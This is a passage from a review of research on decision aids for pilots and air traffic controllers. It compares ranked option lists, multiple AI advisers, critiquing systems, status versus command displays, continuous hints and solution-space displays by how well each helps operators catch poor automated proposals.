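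In this invented example, the program combines factors in the simplest way, by multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results. Airport A rates 0.9 for medical services and 0.5 for weather, while B rates 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for medical services and 0.3 for weather, A scores 0.78 and B 0.69. If the pilot changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, A drops to 0.66 and B rises to 0.78. The pilot learns that the ranking depends on how much the medical services matter, which a list alone would not have shown. But the sliders cover only the factors that the designers included, so if the program ignores how uncertain a forecast is, the pilot cannot correct for that by changing the weights.

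NASA first tried these tools with people on the ground assisting aircraft. In a small simulation, the participants found the recommendations more acceptable and had more confidence in them with the full version. They also took longer to send the aircraft a revised flight plan, even when they had not adjusted anything. They may have spent the extra time thinking about the options or just reading a fuller screen.

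Researchers then put the planner on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator at the University of Iowa and tested it with twelve airline pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios of 12 to 15 minutes, three with the full version and three with a reduced one. Both versions recommended four options, but the reduced one did not show the reasons or the sliders. The scenarios ranged from mild to severe and included a medical emergency and a fire in a wheel well.

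The full version did not significantly affect pilots' workload, the time they took to resolve a problem or their rating of how well they understood the situation. The sliders let pilots question the computer's priorities, but five of the twelve never moved one, and two did so in only one scenario. The researchers noted that the pilots had received very little training with the tools.

Camera recordings showed that the pilots looked at the tablet about 47 per cent of the time with the full version and 34 per cent with the reduced one. But the full version also moved the emergency checklists from paper to the tablet, and the share of time that pilots spent on paper documents fell from 18 to 10 per cent. The recordings therefore don't show whether the pilots spent the extra tablet time examining the recommendations or reading the checklists.

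Most of the pilots took the planner's top option when the problem was mild. In the severe scenarios, only four of the twelve took it with the full version and six with the reduced one. Four pilots rejected all the options with the full version, and three did with the reduced one. Airline pilots can evidently consider options that aren't on a list, at least when an emergency makes them think hard about where to land.

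These counts don't show whether the pilots rejected the right options, because the researchers did not deliberately include a poor one. The experiment also did not test the effect of the number of proposals, since both versions offered four. Zhang and colleagues gave professional pilots up to three recommended airports, but did not compare three with one either.

### Lists of resolutions for controllers

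Designers of conflict-resolution aids have also favoured lists. The American research organisation MITRE developed PARR (Problem Analysis, Resolution and Ranking), which gave en-route controllers a ranked list of solutions to a conflict. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, planned ranked solutions for its Conflict Resolution Assistant (CORA). No published test of either aid seems to have included a deliberately poor solution and compared a list with a single proposal.

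A good practical reason to list several solutions is that controllers solve the same conflict in different ways. The Shannon controllers accepted 75 per cent of their own earlier solutions and 57 per cent of a colleague's. At those rates, a controller who saw both and judged them independently would find at least one acceptable about 89 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a controller who dislikes one solution to an awkward conflict may well dislike the other.

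Offering controllers several proposals, including a familiar one, would lead them to reject fewer sound proposals, but that would not mean they had become better at spotting poor ones. A controller who always finds a familiar proposal on the list may even stop looking sooner, although that proposal can still be wrong.

The AMANDA system could have provided a useful test, because its program, STAR, calculated several trajectories but showed the controller only one. Researchers could have shown half the controllers the best two or three. But these trajectories would all have followed the same strategy, so a controller who had overlooked a third aircraft would have needed STAR's conflict warning more than a choice of turning angles.

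### Several AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to advice from several AI systems. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the part of the study that varied the number of advisers. Each of the 260 answered 50 yes-or-no questions in one of three areas: whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They answered once alone, then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

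Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 questions, or 70 per cent. The participants were right about 64 per cent of the time before they saw any advice. In the income task, they averaged about 73.7 per cent with three advisers, compared with 70.6 per cent with one. In the dating task, the median was 68 per cent with three advisers and 64 per cent with one. Both differences were statistically significant. In the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

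If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. With five, it is right about 84 per cent of the time. But these advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Routes listed by a single flight-planning program also share mistakes, usually to a greater degree.

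Tsuchiya and Baba also compared questions on which all three advisers agreed and questions on which they split two to one. The table shows how often, on average, participants kept a correct first answer when the majority was wrong, and changed a wrong first answer when the majority was right.

| Task | Kept own correct answer: advisers agreed | Kept own correct answer: advisers split | Switched to correct majority: advisers agreed | Switched to correct majority: advisers split |
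|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When the advisers disagreed, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer but also much less likely to give up a wrong one, so the result does not clearly support showing options that differ. In the income task, participants abandoned a correct answer for a unanimous wrong one 79 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer for a unanimous right one 90 per cent of the time. When the advisers split, the figures were 40 and 46 per cent. Disagreement made people switch less often but hardly improved their judgement of when to switch. The other two tasks show the same pattern.

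The cases in which all the advisers agreed are also relevant to fixation. When all the advisers are wrong, the set contains no good answer, and keeping one's own correct answer is the closest this experiment comes to making one's own plan. With one adviser, participants kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 49 per cent of cases in the income task, 73 per cent in the reoffending task and 56 per cent in the dating task. With three advisers who agreed, these figures fell to 21, 42 and 32 per cent. The formula represents this drop as a fall in e. The comparison is rough because questions that mislead all three advisers are probably harder than those that mislead one, and the participants were different people.

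One participant who had followed the majority wrote that repeated disagreement from the AI made the majority seem more correct. On average, participants' confidence rose when the advisers agreed and usually fell when they split. When five advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to hesitation and confusion.

The experiment only partly resembles flight planning. These advisers answered the same question separately and could agree, whereas routes from different classes always differ, so a pilot shown one northern and one southern route has no majority to follow. Participants also had to identify the features in each adviser's explanation before continuing, which forced them to read advice that a busy captain might skip.

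Second opinions from people have a similar effect. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants received an AI model's prediction, and some also saw other people's opinions. These second opinions made participants less likely to follow the model when it was wrong, especially when the other people mostly disagreed with it. But they also made participants less likely to follow the model when it was right, and had no significant effect on how often participants relied on it appropriately.

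This result is relevant to a captain who asks a dispatcher about a proposed diversion. The dispatcher's doubts may lead the captain to reject a good route as well as a poor one. But the captain has better reason to listen than these participants did, because dispatchers know much more about routes than the participants knew about one another's judgement.

### Looking at the options or just choosing one

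If several proposals work as Layton and colleagues hoped, operators should examine the evidence more closely before they choose. A count of final choices cannot show whether they did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the general point that a person's agreement with an AI system does not reveal how the advice influenced them. The record is the same whether a pilot takes the western route after studying the storms or because it is at the top of the list.

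| Test | What differed between conditions | Participants | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | Full list, short list, single choice or organised information | 18 people in a military simulation | None; accuracy, speed and ratings |
| NASA's diversion planner | Four options with or without reasons and sliders | 12 airline pilots | Time spent looking at the tablet, mixed with checklist reading |
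| Tsuchiya and Baba | One, three or five AI advisers | 260 crowdworkers | None beyond the compulsory reading; first and final answers |
| *Does More Advice Help?* | AI advice with or without other people's opinions | People making predictions in an experiment | None; reliance on right and wrong advice |

Only the NASA test used professionals and recorded where they looked, but it did not vary the number of proposals. The two tests that did vary it relied mainly on people's answers. The crowdworker test found that three advisers slightly improved accuracy in two of three tasks. The test with decision aids found no sign that a list reduced the damage from wrong advice.

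Researchers could test the original suggestion directly by giving some pilots one route and others the best route on each side of the storm, unranked. Some scenarios would need a poor single route and a pair that includes a good one, and others would need a pair in which both routes are poor. The program would log which weather maps the pilots opened, as the Test Bed did, and the researchers would ask the pilots to think aloud. This would show whether having a choice made pilots consider the forecast, and whether those who considered it chose better routes.

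Detecting an effect on pilots' final choices would require many more pilots than anyone has tested so far. If 40 per cent of pilots accept a poor route shown alone, and 20 per cent accept it when a second route is also shown, an experiment with one such decision per pilot would need about 80 pilots per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Changes in what pilots look at may be easier to detect. With only ten pilots per group, Layton and colleagues found that those who received a finished route in Case 1 opened the display of jet routes less often.

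## Other designs that keep the operator judging

A display with two or three routes still shows the pilot finished routes before he has done any planning. Designers can also have the computer give feedback on the person's own plan, report a problem without recommending a solution, point out useful facts throughout the flight, or show a controller which turns are safe.

### A critic that comments on the person's plan

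A critiquing system, or critic, comments on a person's finished or partial solution. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critics as well suited to open-ended problems and to users unwilling to hand over a decision, because critics can work with limited knowledge. For example, a program that has only the fuel rules cannot find a good route round a storm, but it can flag a route that would leave the aircraft with too little fuel on arrival.

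A controlled test of critics took place in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist has to find out whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells that carry known markers, called antigens. If a cell with a certain antigen does not react, the patient probably lacks the antibody to it, and the technologist crosses that antibody off. The remaining antibodies have to account for all the reactions. Some antibodies react only weakly with certain cells, so a technologist can cross off one that the patient has. A critic programmed to check for this can object as soon as the technologist does it.

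Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critic with technologists without decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). This is far stronger statistical evidence than any of the flight-planning results, though a p-value does not measure how many errors the critic prevented.

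The comparison shows that a critic is better than no help, but not whether it is better than a machine proposal. In the group's work on the same task, an assistant that automated part of the analysis led technologists into new errors, while the critic did not. Philip Smith, one of the researchers, also worked on the flight-planning experiments, where an automatic proposal seemed to do similar harm.

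A critic's mistakes should be less damaging because the person has examined the evidence and made a plan before the critic comments. If the critic misses a flaw, the person is usually no worse off than they would be without a critic. That changes if people start to plan carelessly because they expect the critic to catch their errors, and then assume a plan is sound when the critic doesn't comment.

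The blood-bank result may not carry over to pilots. Technologists work with rules that experts largely agree on, so a program can often detect a wrong step. In Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment, pilots disagreed about which side of the storm to pass, and a critic that enforced either preference would have annoyed many of them.

A critic can also have the same flaw as the program it replaces. If the Flight-Planning Test Bed had criticised routes instead of proposing them, it would still have treated the forecast as certain. It would have flagged the moderate turbulence on A9's western route and nothing on the eastern one, which would have strengthened the reasoning that led him to the poor choice. To help him, the critic would have needed a rule about how far storms can stray from their forecast positions.

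Such rules produce false objections. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of pilots' plans have a serious flaw, and that a critic objects to 80 per cent of the flawed plans and 10 per cent of the sound ones. In 1,000 plans, it would raise 40 correct objections and 95 false ones. With about seven in ten objections mistaken, pilots might soon stop reading them.

A critic also leaves all the searching to the person, as the sketching version of the Test Bed did, because a comment that a route is inefficient doesn't supply a better one. A controller needs the comment before issuing the instruction, which may be only seconds after thinking of it. AMANDA allowed time for this by checking the controller's chosen strategy for new conflicts before anyone instructed an aircraft.

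### Asking the operator to contribute first

A computer can propose a complete solution but require the person to do part of the work first. *Fault management in supervisory control* describes a test in which thirty students on maritime courses diagnosed disturbances in a system they were supervising. With an interactive tool, they had to supply the values of the symptoms before they got advice, while an automatic tool gave them the correct action without this step. Both tools gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the automatic one.

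The advice was correct, so these students did not go wrong by following a poor proposal. Collecting the symptoms may have helped them understand why the advice fitted and apply it properly. The experiment did not test whether they would also have caught bad advice. Pilots using the on-request version of the Test Bed also had to set their limits first, but three of the ten still took the eastern route.

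A stricter design withholds the proposal until the person has made a first decision. Zhang and colleagues say in their review of earlier research that this and similar measures make people engage with the advice, but that people dislike using them. The person also has no help while making the first decision, when a pilot with a sick passenger most needs it.

Some of the pilots in their own diversion study nevertheless suggested the same thing. One compared it with good practice between two pilots, where the captain asks for the first officer's view before naming a favourite airport, because the first officer will probably agree with a choice the captain has already announced. Mutual control needs this independence, which is lost when the computer presents its proposal first.

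### Information instead of commands

During in-flight icing, it can matter a great deal whether a computer describes the problem or prescribes an action. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. A tailplane stall calls for nearly the opposite, pulling back on the controls and usually retracting the flaps. If the computer mistakes one for the other, a pilot who follows its instructions will make the stall worse.

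Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested both kinds of aid with 27 pilots. Nine flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, for a total of 180 per group. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate and whether the type of icing was familiar.

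Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar.

A status display reports a condition, such as "ice on the tailplane", and leaves the pilot to work out what to do. To do that, he has to recall how such ice affects the aircraft, and he may notice that the aircraft is not behaving that way. A command lets him skip this step. But a pilot who believes a false status report will work out the wrong action himself, which may be why the status display also did some harm. When the icing is unfamiliar, he has less experience to compare the report with.

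Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. An invented example shows how the choice depends on reliability. Suppose a correct command is worth 12 points and a wrong one costs 30, while a correct status report is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 10. If r is the share of cases in which the computer is right, the two displays are equally good when:

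12r − 30(1 − r) = 10r − 10(1 − r)

This gives r = 20/22, or about 91 per cent. The status display is better below that value, and the command display is better above it. So a command display can be the right choice even if it is sometimes wrong, particularly when there is no time to work out an action from a status report, as with the collision-avoidance commands of TCAS.

For a route round a storm, useful status information would include the forecast's typical error. In Case 3, a display could have shown the gap between the two storms next to the usual error in their forecast positions. A pilot could then have seen the problem without thinking of it himself. A status display that reported only turbulence and fuel would have lacked the forecast error, as did the program that proposed the route.

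### Continuous support for pilots

Operators can start preparing before they have a decision to make. In the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, 32 airline pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulation with a tablet beside them. Eight pilots used each of the four versions of the tablet program. All four could show the surrounding airports on a map and in a table, with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival.

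The baseline version showed only this information, and only once an emergency began. One version added recommendations at that point. Another gave only hints, marking possible limitations in yellow or red starting in normal flight. It adjusted the marks when the pilot selected the type of emergency. A combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

One of the three scenarios contained a poor proposal. About an hour before landing at Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The program's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternate. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. The program had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only the data in the table. Pilots who asked about traffic learned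 that Hanover was filling up.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Ruled out Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

This repeats the pattern of Case 3 with different pilots, a different program and a different kind of decision. Zhang and colleagues report a significant difference between the recommendation and baseline versions in a one-sided test (p = 0.02); a two-sided test gives about 0.04. The pilots who chose Hanover had not considered the traffic, although four other pilots raised it unprompted while the researchers were preparing the scenario. This is good evidence that pilots can fail to apply what they know, and that a general warning about the program's limits does little to prevent it.

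The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the baseline. Comparing continuous hints directly with recommendations (four poor choices against six) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.61, and comparing the combined version with recommendations alone gives about 0.31, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

Pilots avoided Hanover most often with the baseline version, which gave no advice. But two of its eight users did so because Berlin was closer, without considering the traffic, so the choices alone overstate how many users considered it. Still, 30 of the 32 pilots said the program's main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which the baseline version already provided.

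The coloured hints also influenced choices. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the program marked in red. Baseline pilots either barely mentioned this or dismissed it. Many pilots with the other versions found the red mark hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine, and one said it made him look at Hanover. A designer who replaces recommendations with highlights may therefore still steer pilots less openly towards one airport.

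Earlier preparation did not slow pilots down in an emergency. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots decided on average 99 seconds sooner with continuous hints than with the baseline version, and 119 seconds sooner with the combined version. With recommendations alone, they decided 85 seconds sooner, but this difference was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. In the Hamburg scenario, which involved no time pressure, the versions did not differ significantly.

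In the remaining scenario, preparation seems to have saved time. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich. Some pilots who had seen the hints had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the combined version's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who received only recommendations had to check the proposal first and took 82 seconds longer on average, though this difference too was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

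The researchers expected pilots to dislike the proposal to land at Casablanca, because the four pilots they consulted beforehand preferred Faro or Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight pilots in the baseline group. Without that group, the researchers might have mistaken a sensible choice for overreliance.

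Preparation helps only if the emergency resembles the one the pilot prepared for. Pilots in the Hamburg scenario had mostly planned for a quick landing and then had to choose an airport convenient for the airline and the passengers. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes on emergency procedures while the aircraft kept flying, so they had to reassess their situation. The study also tested each pilot alone, and 30 of the 32 were first officers. In an airliner, the second pilot might have asked about the traffic.

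Zhang and colleagues call the broader approach process-oriented support. The computer helps with the hardest part of a decision, which for a diversion is gathering information. Any recommendation comes late, when the pilot can use it to confirm or challenge a plan. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) takes up this approach and cites the diversion study as evidence that it leads to more appropriate reliance. The pilots' remarks and working methods support that view, but the number who chose Hanover does not establish it.

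### Showing controllers which solutions are safe

A display can show controllers the effect of every possible turn and leave the choice to them. In the late 1990s, a European research programme called PHARE set out to build highly automated conflict-resolution tools but dropped the idea early because controllers opposed it. It then developed the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, which marks the parts of an aircraft's planned path where it would be in conflict. Researchers call the set of safe actions shown on such a display the "solution space".

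The solution-space diagram is a circle around a selected aircraft. Each direction from the centre represents a heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Each of the other aircraft blocks a triangular zone of headings and speeds that would lead to a loss of separation. If the selected aircraft's current heading and speed fall inside a triangle, there is a conflict, and the controller resolves it by choosing a heading and speed outside all the triangles.

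In the three-aircraft example, the diagram for AFR124 would show that BAW456 blocks every heading from about 7 degrees left of its course to 13 degrees right. BAW678 blocks every left turn of up to 90 degrees, because AFR124 would eventually come too close to it if both aircraft held their courses. The poor proposal, a 10-degree left turn, clears BAW456's triangle but falls inside BAW678's. Without projecting any tracks, a controller could see this and that a 15-degree right turn would avoid both aircraft.

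The diagram shows only what its model includes. If BAW678 were at another level and about to climb to 35,000 feet, a diagram based on present altitudes would show the left turn as safe. Each diagram also covers only one aircraft, so the controller would have to open the one for BAW456 to see that turning that aircraft instead would solve the problem.

Delft researchers tested whether such a display helps people spot faulty machine advice. Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated traffic using the solution-space diagram. The computer occasionally proposed an instruction and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In some scenarios, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 miles behind its true one. The diagram and the proposals both used this false position, so three of the four proposals were wrong. The radar screen still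 showed the aircraft's true position.

Participants could detect the fault by noticing that a triangle in the diagram did not point towards the aircraft that had produced it. Half of them had a display that made this easier by letting them click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

In the more complex traffic, participants with the highlighting correctly diagnosed the fault significantly more often (p = 0.046). But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong proposals, and only three of the sixteen participants rejected nearly all of them. Some participants apparently worked out what was wrong with the data and still accepted proposals based on it. They may have accepted the proposals before they found the fault, so this is not clear evidence that they knowingly accepted bad ones.

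Many participants also accepted proposals to gain manual control. They could control an aircraft by hand only after responding to a proposal for it, so they pressed "accept" and then changed the instruction. Pressing "reject" would also have given them control, but "accept" was more convenient. A count of accepted proposals would have badly misrepresented what they thought of the computer's advice.

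Everyone in this experiment had the diagram and only the highlighting varied, so the experiment does not show whether having a diagram helps people catch more poor proposals. In one of the four conditions, the highlighting also led people to look at more diagrams, and they took longer to respond to proposals.

The researchers also pointed out that a display of all the safe actions helps people judge a proposal but shows them alternatives they may like better. Controllers who already reject many sound proposals could reject even more. This matters less if the computer makes no proposals and controllers use the display to solve conflicts themselves. Klomp took that approach in his Delft dissertation, using automation to show the limits of safe action while controllers keep their present role and responsibilities.

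Working controllers now use a display of this kind. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht control centre, which handles upper airspace, introduced one called LORD in 2024. Clark Borst, who helped originate the approach, told TU Delft that it helps controllers quickly decide which solution is best. Its adoption shows that controllers will accept such a tool, but doesn't show how well they would judge a faulty proposal with it.

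These displays can lead to inefficient routes. According to Zou and colleagues, one type lets the controller add only one turning point at a time, which can waste distance when several aircraft are in the way. They built a program that searches the same space for a complete route with several turning points. In a test on Dutch airspace, its fastest version took an average of 3.69 milliseconds per route, quick enough for a controller to try one idea after another. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes. If the program shows a complete route before the controller has considered the traffic, it could bring back the problem the display was meant to avoid.

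### How the designs compare

| Design | Who plans first | Time cost | Protection against poor proposals | Protection against the person's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | The person | Planning by hand, then reading the comments | The person has a plan before the computer comments; not tested in aviation | Strong evidence among medical technologists; none where the critic shares the person's blind spot |
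| Advice after the person enters the symptoms | The person gathers the facts, then the computer proposes | Finding and entering the facts | Unknown, because the advice tested was correct | Fewer incorrect actions among maritime students than with automatic advice |
| Status display | The computer describes the problem, and the pilot chooses the action | Working out the action | Wrong reports do harm, but less than wrong commands | Better handling of icing when the report is right |
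| Continuous hints | The pilot, during normal flight | Attention before an emergency; no measured delay during one | 4 of 8 chose the poor airport, against 6 of 8 with recommendations; could be chance | Points out limitations a pilot might miss, but can exaggerate minor ones |
| Hints, then recommendations | The pilot, during normal flight | As above; fastest average decisions in the two urgent scenarios | 3 of 8 chose the poor airport; could be chance | The recommendation can challenge the pilot's prepared plan |
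| Solution-space display | The controller, unless the computer also makes proposals | Opening and reading the diagrams | Highlighting helped people diagnose faulty data in complex traffic, with no clear gain in rejections | Shows conflicts the controller has overlooked, if the model includes them |
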